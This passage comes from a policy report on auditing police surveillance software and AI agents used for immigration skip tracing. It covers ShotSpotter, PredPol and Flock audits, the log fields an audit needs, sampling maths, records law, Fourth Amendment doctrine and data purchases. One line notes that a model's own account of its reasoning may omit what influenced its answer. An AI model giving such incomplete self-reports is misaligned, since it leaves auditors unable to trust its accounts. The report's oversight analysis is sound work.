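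The inspector general also searched officers' reports of street stops and found another 1,366 that mentioned ShotSpotter but matched no alert. In a sample of these, many officers referred to how often alerts came from the neighbourhood, not to a particular alert. The software had changed how some officers saw the people who lived there. An agent could have a similar effect if it kept returning addresses in the same apartment building.

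In June 2024 the New York City comptroller, an elected official who audits city agencies, published *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, which examined the department's contract with the company. The audit found that officers responded to 940 alerts in June 2023. They confirmed 122 as shootings (13 per cent), judged 47 to be false, and could not determine whether the other 771 were shootings. They spent about 427 hours on the alerts they did not confirm.

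The company was meeting its contract in most of the city because the contract measured something else:

score = alerts sent ÷ (alerts sent + shootings missed + shootings wrongly dismissed)

False alerts count as alerts sent, so they raise the score. In February 2022 the company sent 105 alerts in Manhattan, missed 25 shootings and wrongly dismissed 5, so it scored 105 ÷ 135, or 78 per cent, against a target of 90. It could have reached the target that month by sending 165 more alerts, even if none of them had been for gunfire. An agency would create the same incentive if it paid an AI agent's vendor based on the share of cases in which the agent returned any address, right or wrong.

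A company spokesperson told ASIS International that ShotSpotter was 97 per cent accurate. The police objected that confirmed shootings are a poor measure, because officers may find no evidence of a real shooting or may find it later. The objection is partly right. Between 13 and 95 per cent of alerts in June 2023 were correct, depending on how many of that month's 771 unsettled alerts were real gunfire. The comptroller's data cannot narrow that range, and the police did not track whether unsettled alerts were confirmed later.

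The police also said that ShotSpotter got officers to shootings faster. The auditors found that officers arrived 1 minute 38 seconds sooner after a ShotSpotter alert than after an emergency call, much less than the five-minute gain in published data.

### The Plainfield predictions

No official ordered the best-known audit of PredPol. Reporters for The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) were able to examine the software's fairness because the company had left 5.9 million predictions on an unsecured server. Neighbourhoods with few predictions tended to be whiter and better off, and many went years without one.

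The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) tested the accuracy of predictions made for police in Plainfield, New Jersey. The reporters needed to know where officers had patrolled, since a patrol might have prevented the predicted crime. Of the 38 departments they asked, only Plainfield supplied more than a day's worth of usable data. The reporters took 23,760 predictions from 2018, removed the 129 whose locations officers had visited, and looked for a reported crime of the predicted type in the predicted place during the same shift. Fewer than 100 of the remaining 23,631 predictions matched, which is under half a per cent.

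People report fewer than half of all crimes, so some predictions may have been right without anybody knowing. The software also made about 80 predictions a day in a city that never had more than 22 reported crimes in a day, so most of its predictions would have been wrong even if it had predicted every reported crime.

A low success rate does not show that the police would have done better without the software. The Los Angeles inspector general cited a published trial, co-authored by PredPol's founders, in which crime was almost twice as likely in the places the software chose as in those human analysts chose. The founders had an interest in the result, but their design was better in one respect because it compared the software with people doing the same job. An audit of an agent should make the same comparison by giving some of the agent's cases to human skip tracers.

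### What happened after the audits

LASER is the only one of these programmes that an audit clearly helped to end. The inspector general reported in March 2019, and on 9 April the Police Commission questioned the department's leaders, who ended the programme the next day. A spokesman said the data were "inconsistent", which was also the inspector general's main complaint, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders* (2019). But activists had long campaigned against LASER and had sued the city for records. The department had also suspended the offender lists, the most harshly criticised part of LASER, in August 2018, before the audit was done.

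BuzzFeed News reported that the police chief ended the use of PredPol in April 2020 and blamed the pandemic's effect on the budget, while activists credited their own campaign. Neither side credited the audit. The budget explanation is a little odd, because the inspector general had noted in 2019 that the company was supplying the software for free.

Chicago had extended its ShotSpotter contract eight months before its inspector general reported on the system, and the report made no recommendations. The system stayed until 2024, when Mayor Brandon Johnson, who had campaigned against it, ended the contract. His decision was political, though the audit gave opponents useful figures. The city may soon reverse it. In October, WTTW News' *Chicago to Test New Gunshot Detection System* (2026) reported that the city would try a new system in six police districts. Voters then backed the return of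 gunshot detection by a large margin, according to CBS News' *Chicago voters back return of gunshot detection technology*. On 18 November the council gave the city's procurement chief thirty days to award a contract or explain the delay, according to Lum's *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement* (2026).

New evidence might justify the reversal. Hecke (2026), in *Study*, describes a working paper on more than 41,000 people shot in Chicago. Victims in areas with ShotSpotter were less likely to die than those nearby. The difference could amount to 49 lives a year, though the researchers say they cannot prove that the system caused it. The 2021 audit counted evidence of crimes, not survivors, so it would have missed the benefit of alerts that produced no evidence but may have helped an ambulance reach someone in time.

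In an audit, the New York City comptroller recommended that the police not renew their ShotSpotter contract without a fuller evaluation. Eight months later, the comptroller sent the renewal back because it lacked legal approvals and included an extra one-year option that city rules did not allow. The audit "was not a factor", according to the New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025), because the office can reject a contract only on procedural grounds.

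Plainfield had dropped PredPol before The Markup tested it. The company, by then called Geolitica, was already closing.

### Flock's search logs

The most revealing audits of how police use these systems have come from outside government. When an officer searches Flock's network of licence-plate cameras, the software prompts for a reason and logs the search. Departments whose cameras the officer searched can see the entry, so one small town's log may include searches from across the country.

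In May 2025, 404 Media reported on a log of Flock searches from Danville, Illinois, that researchers had obtained through a public records request. It contained more than 4,000 searches that state and local police had made for federal immigration authorities or with an apparent immigration purpose. Some officers outside Danville had typed "ICE" or "immigration" as the reason. ICE had no contract with Flock at the time.

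The same month, 404 Media found that an officer in Johnson County, Texas, had searched more than 83,000 cameras for a woman and logged a reason that began "had an abortion". The sheriff said her family feared for her safety, and Flock defended the search as a missing-person case. Documents published in October 2025 by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, showed that the logged reason was more accurate than the official explanation. Deputies had opened a "death investigation" into the fetus and asked prosecutors about charging the woman.

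The EFF later analysed more than 12 million searches by over 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025. More than fifty agencies had run searches connected with protests. More than eighty had used derogatory or stereotyped terms for Romani people, in some cases without mentioning a crime.

Flock responded by restricting some searches across state lines and adding filters for words such as "immigration" and "abortion" in states whose laws forbid those uses. It also planned to add a menu of offence types, and it paused its pilot programmes with federal immigration agencies in August 2025. Some cities cut off outside access or ended their contracts. The word filters are the weakest of these measures because an officer who knows about them can type "investigation" instead, which keeps the search's real purpose out of the log.

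### What an agent changes

A Flock log has one line for each search. In the Reyes case, each search would look reasonable on its own, because the agent made its mistake between searches, when it linked the two records. An auditor therefore has to examine all the searches and the agent's steps between them.

The records of an agent's searches may be scattered across several companies. The data broker logs one query and the licence-plate company logs another, and only the contractor running the agent can connect them. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a three-day exercise with thirty experts. They warn that a supervisor may see only the final output even when the important event happened much earlier, and that someone else may control the logs.

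The reasons logged for searches also become less informative, because an agent can enter something plausible in Flock's field for why a search is necessary. For the Columbus man's car, it might write "locate subject of immigration case", which would fit the contractor's assignment but be wrong about the man. The auditors who read the Danville log learned a great deal from officers' careless typing. To preserve some of that information, a log should keep the person's original instruction and mark any reason that an agent wrote. Auditors can then check whether the instruction belongs to a real case.

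Vendors may also update the model between searches, so an error rate measured in March is weak evidence about a system that got a new model or access to a new database in April. Rerunning an old search will not show what happened, because the agent may take different steps and the broker's records will have changed. The log must therefore store what the agent received during the original search.

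### What the log should contain

*AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) proposes that agents log their goals, plans, searches, confidence scores and outcomes, along with any human decision to approve, change or refuse an action. Jenkins and colleagues add the model version and the data involved. The Los Angeles inspector general, writing before language-model agents existed, wanted the police to record why they had selected each person, what they did and what resulted. Together these proposals cover most of what an auditor would need. The table applies them to the Reyes search.

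| Field | What the log would contain |
|---|---|
| Person responsible and case number | The contractor's analyst and ICE's file on Reyes |
| Original instruction | Find Reyes's current home |
| Versions of the model, software and rules | Whatever the contractor was running that day |
| Each search, with its time, source, reason and filters | The broker query, limited to Ohio; then the plate readings and social media |
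| Everything that came back, including results the agent did not use | Two records, one without a day or month of birth |
| Each link between records, with the fields that matched, conflicted or were missing | Same name and birth year; full birth date not compared |
| Intermediate conclusions | The car stood at Birch Road on six weekends, so its owner lives there |
| Final answer and what its score means | 212 Birch Road, 94 out of 100 |
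| Human review | Who opened which sources, for how long, and what they decided |
| Outcome | Officers visited; Reyes did not live there |

An auditor could find the cause of the error in a few minutes from the fourth and sixth rows, but would have no reason to doubt the answer after seeing only the eighth.

The software around the model should record the searches automatically. A language model can also write an account of its reasoning, but the account may leave out things that influenced the answer. Khan and colleagues recommend signing the log cryptographically, which would show if a contractor altered it after a complaint.

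A complete log would intrude on privacy, because it would contain the sister's address, her family photographs and the movements of a man nobody was looking for. Jenkins and colleagues suggest keeping such logs in layers, with different access for different readers. Most auditors of the Reyes search would need to know that the birth dates did not match, but would not need to see the photographs. An agency could also delete the photographs sooner than the record of the search.

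### How many leads to check

An auditor does not have to check every address. To estimate an error rate p to within a margin E, with 95 per cent confidence, the necessary number of randomly chosen leads is about

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ E²

If the error rate is near 10 per cent and the auditor wants an estimate within 2 percentage points, the required sample is 3.84 × 0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 0.02², or about 865 leads. The number would be nearly the same for a batch of 50,000 addresses as for a million. At an illustrative half-hour per lead, the work would take about 430 hours. The labour would cost little compared with the $57.1 million of orders ICE placed under the programme in August 2026.

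An audit that finds no errors sets only a probable upper limit on the error rate. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3 ÷ n, so higher error rates are implausible. A vendor that reports no mistakes in 100 test cases has shown only that the rate is probably below 3 per cent. In a monthly batch of 50,000 addresses, up to 1,500 could still be wrong.

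The sample of 865 would also give little information about the people most at risk. If 5 per cent of leads concern people whose names are as common in their area as Daniel Reyes's might be, the sample would include about 43 such leads. The margin of error for an error rate near 10 per cent would then be about 9 percentage points instead of 2. An audit of fairness needs a separate, larger sample of these leads. If the vendor changes the model during the period, auditors also need a sample for each version.

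Auditors should choose their sample from all the leads the agent returned, before officers decide which to pursue. Officers probably skip the least convincing leads, so a sample of only the addresses they visit would make the agent look more accurate than it is.

### Counting failed visits

An agency that counts only arrests will miss the mistake at Birch Road, where nobody was arrested. Agencies tend to publish arrests; an ICE official, for example, claimed arrests at four out of five locations. That figure does not show how often the addresses were right, because officers may arrest someone other than the person they came for, and nothing is public about what happened at the fifth location.

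Failed visits are harder to interpret than arrests. The person may have been at work, moved last month, or never lived there. The stock phrases in the Los Angeles offender database did not help anyone find out which.

Suppose officers visit 1,000 randomly chosen addresses. They find the right person at 600, establish at 100 that the person does not live there, and learn nothing at the other 300. The error rate could be anywhere from 10 to 40 per cent. As with the unsettled alerts in New York, more visits recorded the same way would not narrow the range. To narrow it, the agency would have to follow up a sample of the 300, preferably by checking documents, since a second visit would disturb the household again.

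Visits that lead to no arrest also matter because they still bring officers to people's doors. The Markup (2021) recounts a Tampa Bay Times investigation of a Florida sheriff who used software to list likely offenders. Deputies checked on people on the list more than 12,500 times, and at least one in ten of those listed were minors.

### The National Archives and the missing log

Auditors cannot examine a log that the agency has deleted. Under the Federal Records Act, federal agencies must preserve their records and may destroy them only on a schedule that the National Archives has approved. On 21 August 2026, the acting chief records officer circulated the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, which explains when material from an AI system counts as a record (Fischer, 2026).

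Whether AI material is a record depends on whether the agency relied on it in a decision, used it for official business, shared it or put it into its own systems. If ICE sends officers to Birch Road, the address and the summary are very likely records. The log is less certain, because the Archives advises that keeping an audit trail in an AI system does not by itself make it a record, though using it in an investigation, for example, does. Results that an agency never acts on are probably not records, but the possible matches that an agent rejected may be the best evidence of a mistake.

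Even a log that counts as a record might not be kept for long. Agencies may destroy an "intermediary" record, one they used to create a later record, as soon as the later one exists. ICE could argue that the log was only a step towards the address report and delete it the same day.

There is a good argument for keeping logs of an AI agent's searches. Agencies' record-keeping policies must protect the rights of people whom the government's actions affect and allow proper scrutiny by Congress, and a log showing why officers went to a house serves both purposes. The National Archives gives the example of an agency that may decide to keep the prompts its staff used when searching for documents under the freedom-of-information law, in case it has to describe the search in court. ICE could keep an AI agent's searches in each case file for the same reason, but each agency makes that decision for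 itself.

The Archives seems to have had chat assistants in mind. Its list of common uses covers answering questions, summarising, drafting, transcribing meetings and revising documents, but not searching several databases and acting on the results. Material that a contractor creates on an agency's behalf can be a federal record, but information on an outside platform does not necessarily count as received by the agency. For skip tracing, a contract clause requiring the company to hand over its logs would be much safer than relying on the Act.

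### Who could audit ICE

The DHS inspector general has the strongest powers. The office can demand the department's records and subpoena documents from contractors, which could include an AI agent's logs. The homeland security secretary may block an audit to protect certain sensitive information, such as details of a criminal investigation, but Congress must be told why. President Trump dismissed many inspectors general in January 2025 but left the one at DHS in place. In early 2026 the office began an audit of how DHS collects, shares and protects biometric and other personal data, with ICE among its first subjects. The audit could cover some of the data that AI agents search, but its announced purpose was not to measure wrong addresses.

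The Government Accountability Office (GAO) can also examine ICE, usually at the request of Congress. Its auditors do not answer to the Department of Homeland Security, and they have long tested whether agencies can support their claims about software. In 2025, House appropriators proposed cutting the GAO's budget by nearly half, but Congress kept it roughly level.

Other federal watchdogs are much weaker than they were. The DHS Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties investigated complaints from the public, so the woman on Birch Road might have written to it. In March 2025, DHS eliminated nearly all of the office's roughly 150 jobs. After advocacy groups sued, the department said the office would continue to perform its legally required duties, with far fewer people.

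In January 2025, President Trump removed the three Democrats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, including Sharon Bradford Franklin. That left one member, too few to open a new inquiry. The board's remit is counterterrorism, so it probably could never have audited ordinary skip tracing, but it might have examined SAFE HAVEN, which ICE bought partly to track terrorist organisations.

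The inspector general could start with the work that skip tracers delivered between December 2025 and May 2026. Staff could draw 865 addresses at random, compare them with what officers found, and subpoena the logs for the wrong ones. If a contractor had kept no logs, the inspector general could still count its errors but might not be able to explain them.

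## Legal limits on searching across many databases

With a complete log, an auditor could list every source the AI agent searched to find Daniel Reyes, but would also need to know whether the agent had a right to search them. The law mostly treats each source separately. A contractor may query a data broker because it pays for an account, and may search licence-plate readings because a company sells access to them. Anybody may read a public post. The agent combined all three to work out where Reyes spends his weekends and whose house it is. In most cases no law required anyone to authorise combining the sources, and nobody did so here.

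Officials could not approve each combination of databases separately, because ten databases allow 1,013 combinations of two or more (2¹⁰ − 10 − 1), before counting the order in which an agent searches them. A workable rule would instead have to cover types of data and types of analysis.

### Permission for each database

Access rules usually depend on the database, the purpose and the user. The federal Driver's Privacy Protection Act, for example, lets a state release a driver's address for a government agency's work, but not for just any purpose. Flock limits its network to officers with accounts.

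An agent can comply with such rules at each step even if no one has considered the search as a whole. It normally works through one person's or one company's account, so the database company cannot tell whether a human chose each query. The analyst states a purpose once, and the agent applies it to everyone it comes across. It looked up the Columbus man's car and his sister's posts to find Reyes, although ICE had no case against either of them.

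The agent also uses the result of one search as the search term for the next. For example, it might find an address in a health insurance file and then search licence-plate records for cars parked nearby. The licence-plate company receives only the address and cannot know that it came from a restricted file. The restrictions may still bind the agency, but someone would have to trace the address back through the log to notice a breach.

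Detectives have always combined records that different people made for different reasons, and banning this would make most investigations impossible. But an AI agent can follow every lead for each of 50,000 names, far more than the few a detective can follow at a time. American courts have begun to consider whether that difference matters under the Constitution.

### Is combining records a "search"?

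The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches. When police look for evidence of a crime, they generally need a warrant, for which they must show a judge probable cause and describe what they will search. None of this applies unless they conduct a "search" in the constitutional sense. The argument that an agent does so runs as follows:

1. The government conducts a search when it intrudes on a reasonable expectation of privacy.
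2. People normally lose that expectation in information they hand to a company.
3. They keep it in records that are unusually revealing and that they did not really choose to share.
4. A collection of records can be that revealing even if no single record in it is.
5. An agent that links many databases assembles such a collection.
6. The agent's work is therefore a search, and police generally need a warrant for it.

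The general test of privacy comes from *Katz v. United States* (1967). Two cases in the 1970s created an exception for information held by companies, known as the third-party doctrine. In *United States v. Miller*, the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in cheques and deposit slips, because the customer took the risk that the bank would pass them on. *Smith v. Maryland* applied the same reasoning to dialled phone numbers. Much of what a data broker sells probably falls under this doctrine.

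In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the US Supreme Court refused to apply the third-party doctrine to a week of records showing which phone masts a suspect's mobile had used. Such records reveal far more than a cheque does, and anyone who carries a phone can hardly avoid creating them. The Court left open whether police could obtain records for a shorter period without a warrant.

The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) closed that gap. After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia in 2019, police obtained a "geofence" warrant, which required Google to identify phones that had been nearby. Google first produced anonymous data for 19 users within 150 metres, then two hours of movements for nine of them, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's. On 29 June 2026, six justices agreed that obtaining his location data was a search, even though the data covered only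 two hours and came from a company.

The Court sent the question of whether the warrant was valid back to the court of appeals. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, points out that a "search" only has to be reasonable, so the ruling does not guarantee real limits on the police. The ruling also came too late to affect Google, which moved the data onto users' devices in 2025 and says it can no longer answer such warrants.

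### The mosaic theory

*Carpenter* and *Chatrie* each concerned one kind of record from one kind of company. To extend constitutional protection to an agent's combination of ordinary records, a court would have to accept the "mosaic" theory that many unprotected facts can together reveal something the Constitution protects.

The theory has some support. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), five justices thought that tracking a car by GPS for four weeks intruded on its driver's privacy, although anyone could have seen each trip. A federal appeals court went further in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021). Baltimore's police had used planes to photograph most of the city by day, showing each person only as a dot. The court held, by eight votes to seven, that accessing the images was a search, partly because police could combine them with ground cameras and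 licence-plate readings to work out who the dots were. No other appeals court has ruled on a practice as similar to the way an agent combines data.

The law professor Orin Kerr argued in 2012 that courts could not apply the mosaic theory consistently. They would have to decide how much data makes a mosaic, which methods count towards it, and whether two agencies' searches should be counted together. An AI agent makes these questions harder because officers cannot know in advance how many records it will combine.

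*Chatrie* could support arguments for or against limits on searching across many databases. The government had asked for a grace period of some hours in which police could look at location data freely. The Supreme Court refused because the Fourth Amendment has never depended on whether an intrusion "goes too far". The government could now argue that if quantity does not matter, a thousand unprotected records are no more protected than one. But the Court also reasoned that officials who can pick any two hours from an "all-encompassing database" have great power over everyone in it, however little they take. An AI agent with access to enough databases gives an agency similar power. This second argument seems closer to the Court's concern, though the Court was discussing phone data that can follow people into their homes.

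Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, asked why phone locations should be protected when bank records, Amazon purchases and Venmo payments can be just as revealing. He added that one company may now hold several of these kinds of data about the same person, which makes it harder to treat them separately. Lower courts have not settled the matter. Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole, notes that Pennsylvania's highest court recently found no reasonable expectation of privacy in ordinary Google search records. NACDL, the national association of criminal defence lawyers, nevertheless describes *Chatrie* in a practice guide as an opening to challenge access to banking and messaging records.

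A court would probably not treat the whole Reyes search as a Fourth Amendment search today. The broker's records resemble the bank's records in *Miller*, and the posts were public. The licence-plate readings are the part most likely to count as a search. Massachusetts's highest court said in 2020 that using enough cameras in enough places could be a search, though using the four cameras in that case was not. *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle* does not bind courts in Ohio. People can also normally object only to intrusions on their own privacy. The agent tracked the wrong man's car, so the Toledo man could not object to the readings.

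### Could a judge give an agent a warrant?

If the law did require a warrant, a judge would face the same problem as in *Chatrie*, where the warrant let the police choose which of the 19 users to examine further and which to identify, with almost no criteria. In a concurring opinion, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson considered those later stages unconstitutional because officers made the important choices without a judge. The officers first asked for further data on all 19 users and reduced the number only because Google insisted.

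A warrant to find Reyes that set no other limits would leave the same choices to the agent's software. A judge could limit the search to named databases and to records with Reyes's full birth date, and require the police to return to court before searching for relatives. These conditions would slow the agent, but they would also have kept it away from Birch Road.

The usual warrant rule applies to searches for evidence of a crime, but deportation is generally a civil matter. ICE could therefore argue for a looser standard in immigration cases, even if a court accepted that an AI agent had conducted a search. Whether a criminal court would then exclude the evidence is a separate question.

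### Webloc and the market in phone locations

An agency may not need a warrant if it can buy the data. Webloc, a product that Pen-Link sells to ICE, provides phone locations from apps and advertising. According to the Citizen Lab's *Uncovering Webloc* (2026), the product gives customers constantly updated records from up to 500 million devices, going back as far as three years. Police departments in Los Angeles, Dallas and Baltimore have also been customers.

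The data come from advertising auctions and from tracking software that developers build into games, weather apps and other apps. When an app shows an advertisement, an automated auction sends details about the user to dozens or hundreds of companies in under a second. Surveillance vendors can collect these details by joining the auction or by buying them from a participant. Each record normally includes a time and an advertising ID, a code that identifies the device, and often includes the device's location.

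A phone identified only by a code probably belongs to somebody who lives at the address where it spends most nights. An agent could identify that person by comparing the address with a broker's records. It could also identify the wrong person, because much advertising data is inaccurate and some locations are only guessed from an IP address. At Birch Road, six weekends of phone data would have led to the same mistake as the licence-plate readings.

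Federal agencies defend such purchases by arguing that they buy only what any company could buy. FBI Director Kash Patel confirmed at a Senate hearing in March 2026 that the bureau buys commercially available information and defended the practice as lawful, according to Developments Today's *The Loophole at the Heart of American Surveillance*. Most government bodies that have considered the question agree, but Tokson (2024), in *Government Purchases of Private Data*, found that some had concluded the Fourth Amendment does regulate purchases.

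ICE has also argued that advertising IDs remove the constitutional problem because they are not phone numbers. *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* (Laperruque and Ringrose, 2026) calls this claim spurious because buyers can work out whose ID it is. The objection holds for an agency that buys the data to find people. The Federal Trade Commission has found that companies routinely link the IDs to names and addresses.

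The argument from the open market is stronger. The Fourth Amendment restrains the government, not private companies, and a company that sells its records does so voluntarily. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* interprets *Chatrie* as a narrow decision about compelling a provider to hand over data. Some of the opinion's wording fits this reading, such as its description of the intrusion as occurring when police "demand the information". Elsewhere the opinion describes the search as occurring when police "acquired" the data or "gained access" to it, which would cover a purchase.

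Laperruque and Ringrose reply that payment should make no difference if the phone's owner never chose to share the data. Their argument is more convincing, because the person loses the same privacy whether police obtain the data with a court order or buy it. But neither *Carpenter* nor *Chatrie* decided the question, as Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* explains.

A test case could take years, partly because people rarely learn that an agency bought their data. In September 2026 the intelligence agencies published their first report on commercial data, which included figures on purchases of sensitive data and some of the spending. Sherman (2026) argues in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?* that Congress should require similar disclosure from federal law enforcement. In 2023 the DHS inspector general found that ICE, CBP and the Secret Service had bought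 phone location data without following the department's own privacy rules.

### Bills to require a warrant

The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop agencies from buying certain data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The House passed it 219 to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. Congress had still not enacted it in July 2026, when Laperruque and Ringrose called legislation the faster way to close this gap.

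Supporters had hoped to attach such a rule to the renewal of Section 702, a law that permits surveillance of foreigners abroad. More than 130 groups asked Congress to do so, according to My Privacy Blog. But the House left for a recess on 11 June without passing even a short-term extension, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). In March, 72 members of Congress had called for an investigation into purchases of location data by ICE and other agencies.

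States can act without waiting for Congress. In 2025, Montana passed a law that restricts its own police from buying data they would normally need a warrant to get, though the law cannot bind ICE.

The federal bill would restrict only part of an agent's work. It focuses on communications, location data and similar customer records, so it could cut off access to Webloc. An agent could probably still search property records, court files and much of a broker's address history, which were enough to cause the first mistake about Reyes.

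### The Pen-Link platform

Pen-Link may soon supply ICE with a system that combines many more kinds of records. *Homeland Security eyes no-bid deal for AI-assisted search* (Wriston and Barragán, 2026) describes an October 2026 notice for a platform to serve HSI. The platform would bring together live wiretaps, call records, phone locations, email, web histories, financial records, social media and data copied from seized phones. It would hold billions of communication records and allow at least 500 people to use it at once.

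An AI assistant would answer investigators' questions in plain English, summarise and map the data, and translate recordings. As described, it resembles a chat assistant more than an agent. However, an agent could later run on the same data, and joining the records is the harder part to build. ICE had not announced a price. It planned to award the contract without competition, and gave other companies until 26 October to show that they could do the work.

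ICE already uses Pen-Link's older software, PLX, for similar records. *DHS is buying access to real time location data* (Guerrero, 2026) reports a $2.9 million PLX contract that began in April and could grow to $8.3 million.

The platform's records would be obtained under very different legal rules. For a wiretap, investigators need a judge's order and must normally explain why ordinary methods would not work. They can often get lists of calls with a subpoena, which requires much less justification. A "tower dump" lists every phone that connected to a mast during a certain period, including those of many people who are not suspected of anything. After *Chatrie*, the police probably need a warrant for one. Once all these records are in one system, a single question can search them all.

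ICE's requirements include a log of every use of the assistant, and it also wants to bar outside companies from training models on its data. The log would help an auditor find out who asked about whom, but not whether the answer drew on a wiretap from an unrelated drugs case. To trace that, each record would need a label with the order that authorised its collection, the case it belongs to and any limits on reuse. The software could then block searches from combining records whose limits conflict. The notice doesn't specify whether the platform will include purchased location data from Webloc. If it does, data obtained without any court order would be held alongside data that required one.

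ICE sometimes relies on the company that holds the data to combine it. Cox (2026) reports in *ICE Is Paying AT&T to Dig Through a Mountain of Call Records* on an internal document about buying access to AT&T's raw data and analytical services. AT&T's analysts convert the data into a usable form for HSI, and ICE expects to use the service much more. AT&T says it provides information under valid legal orders, according to Bot Mutiny's *ICE Pays AT&T for Raw Data and Analysts, 404 Media Reports* (2026). Even if each order is valid, a judge who approves a request for records may not know what the analysts will do with them.

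### The Privacy Act

Congress passed the Privacy Act in 1974, when federal agencies were moving their files onto computers. The Act covers any "system of records", meaning a group of records that an agency controls and looks up by a person's name or another identifier. The agency must publish a notice in the Federal Register describing whose records the system holds, where they come from and how the agency uses them. The agency may keep only information relevant and necessary to its work.

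An agency generally needs a person's written consent to disclose a record about them, but this rule has many exceptions. The broadest is for a "routine use", which must appear in the notice and be compatible with the agency's purpose in collecting the information. Agencies write their own notices and can describe routine uses very broadly.

The Act also requires records to be accurate and complete enough to treat a person fairly when an agency makes a decision about them. That rule seems to forbid acting on half a birth date, but law enforcement agencies can exempt many of their systems from it. The Act protects only US citizens and permanent residents, so the Columbus man could invoke it but the Toledo man might not be able to.

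The Privacy Act is poorly suited to AI agents that search many databases. A data broker's records are normally outside a government agency's control, so the Act applies only once the agency saves the results. If an agent joins records for a few seconds and saves only an address, ICE could argue that it never created a new system of records. The Act's rules on computer matching between databases mainly cover benefits and federal payrolls. It would help if Congress extended them to any automated search that links records about a named person from several sources, even if the agency keeps only the answer.

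### Tax and Medicaid records

Some government databases have their own, stricter laws. In 2025 the Trump administration began to use tax records and data from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, to locate immigrants. The resulting lawsuits tested whether one agency may search another's files for a new purpose.

| Date | Records | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Tax | A judge in Washington refused to block the agreement between the tax agency (IRS) and ICE |
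| August 2025 | Medicaid | A judge in San Francisco blocked the use of 20 states' data for immigration enforcement |
| November 2025 | Tax | A different judge in Washington blocked the IRS from sharing more addresses under its policy |
| December 2025 | Medicaid | The San Francisco judge allowed the sharing of basic details, including addresses, but not other health data |
| February 2026 | Tax | A judge in Massachusetts barred ICE from using the addresses it had received |
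| February 2026 | Tax | An appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal of May 2025 |

The tax rulings conflict less than they seem to because they address different questions. The appeals court considered whether the agreement was lawful as written, while the November case concerned what the IRS had actually done. Tax law lets the IRS disclose an address for certain criminal investigations, but the request must include the taxpayer's name and address, and only officials "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation may use the information. ICE had asked about 1.28 million people, and the IRS had returned roughly 47,000 addresses. In a further ruling in February 2026, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly found that the IRS had broken the law about 42,695 times by releasing addresses when ICE had not properly supplied one.

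Requiring ICE to supply an address in order to get one helps the IRS tell apart two people with the same name. The AI agent in the Reyes search had no such check. The rule about personal involvement also limits the number of requests, because few officials could be personally engaged in thousands of investigations, let alone a million. An agency that gave an AI agent access to tax records would struggle to name the personally engaged official the law requires.

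Judge Vince Chhabria based the first Medicaid ruling on procedure, finding that the agencies had reversed a long-standing policy without properly explaining why. After they explained the change, he allowed them to share addresses because a 1952 statute entitles immigration authorities to information about the identity and location of noncitizens. The statute does not cover their medical histories. The later ruling therefore allowed agencies to share the kind of data that a people-finding agent needs most and that ELITE already takes from the health department.

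These laws can also lead agencies to visit more wrong houses, because an agency that cannot use a reliable government record may turn to a less reliable commercial one. The IRS, for example, might well have known that the Toledo man had moved to Indiana. That risk is a reason to restrict purchased data as well, rather than open the tax files, because people who fear that the IRS will report them may stop paying tax.

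### The German alternative

In February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let the police combine their databases and analyse the data automatically. Hesse used software from Palantir, which also makes ELITE. The court held that police need a legal basis for using existing data for a new purpose, and that the analysis is itself a further intrusion because it can produce new knowledge about a person.

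The data and methods used determine how serious that intrusion is. An analysis is more intrusive if it includes data about witnesses and bystanders, looks for patterns without a specific starting point, or rates how dangerous people are. The court also warned that self-learning systems can become so hard to follow that officials lose control of them. If a law sets few limits on the data and methods, police may use the analysis only against a sufficiently specific danger to interests such as life or liberty. If the legislature restricts them, a lesser danger can be enough. Both laws failed this test, so the court struck down Hamburg's and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to rewrite its own.

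A law on this model could limit an agent without anyone having to predict its searches. The limits below are examples and do not come from the German ruling.

| Reason for the search | Data the agent may use | Methods it may use |
|---|---|---|
| A kidnapped child | Phone locations, licence-plate readings and relatives' records | Its own choice of searches, with a full log |
| A burglary suspect | Records about the suspect and the suspect's own car | Links between records only on a full birth date or equivalent; no searches of relatives |
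| A civil immigration case | Address records about the named person | Fixed look-ups only |

Under the last row, the contractor could have asked the broker for Reyes's address but could not have tracked the car or searched the sister's posts. The agency would find fewer people. It would also have a reason to describe ordinary cases as dangerous ones, so a judge or an independent official would need to check each case's category.

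Limits on data would be easier to enforce than limits on methods, because an agency can disconnect a database. A language model might still infer a family relationship from an address list without a separate search. Building the permissions into the agent would help, but the law would have to define them first. American courts are unlikely to define them, because the German ruling rests on a constitutional right to control one's personal data that the US Constitution does not contain. Congress or a state legislature could adopt the same approach by statute.

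The ruling regulated police data analysis in Germany but did not end it. Hesse amended its law in July 2023 and kept its Palantir software. Bavaria authorised a similar system in 2024, and Baden-Württemberg followed in November 2025. The Society for Civil Rights, a group that brings test cases, has filed new constitutional complaints against the laws in Hesse and Bavaria, arguing that they still let the police analyse too much data about people who are not suspected of anything.

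## Disclosure to defendants in criminal cases

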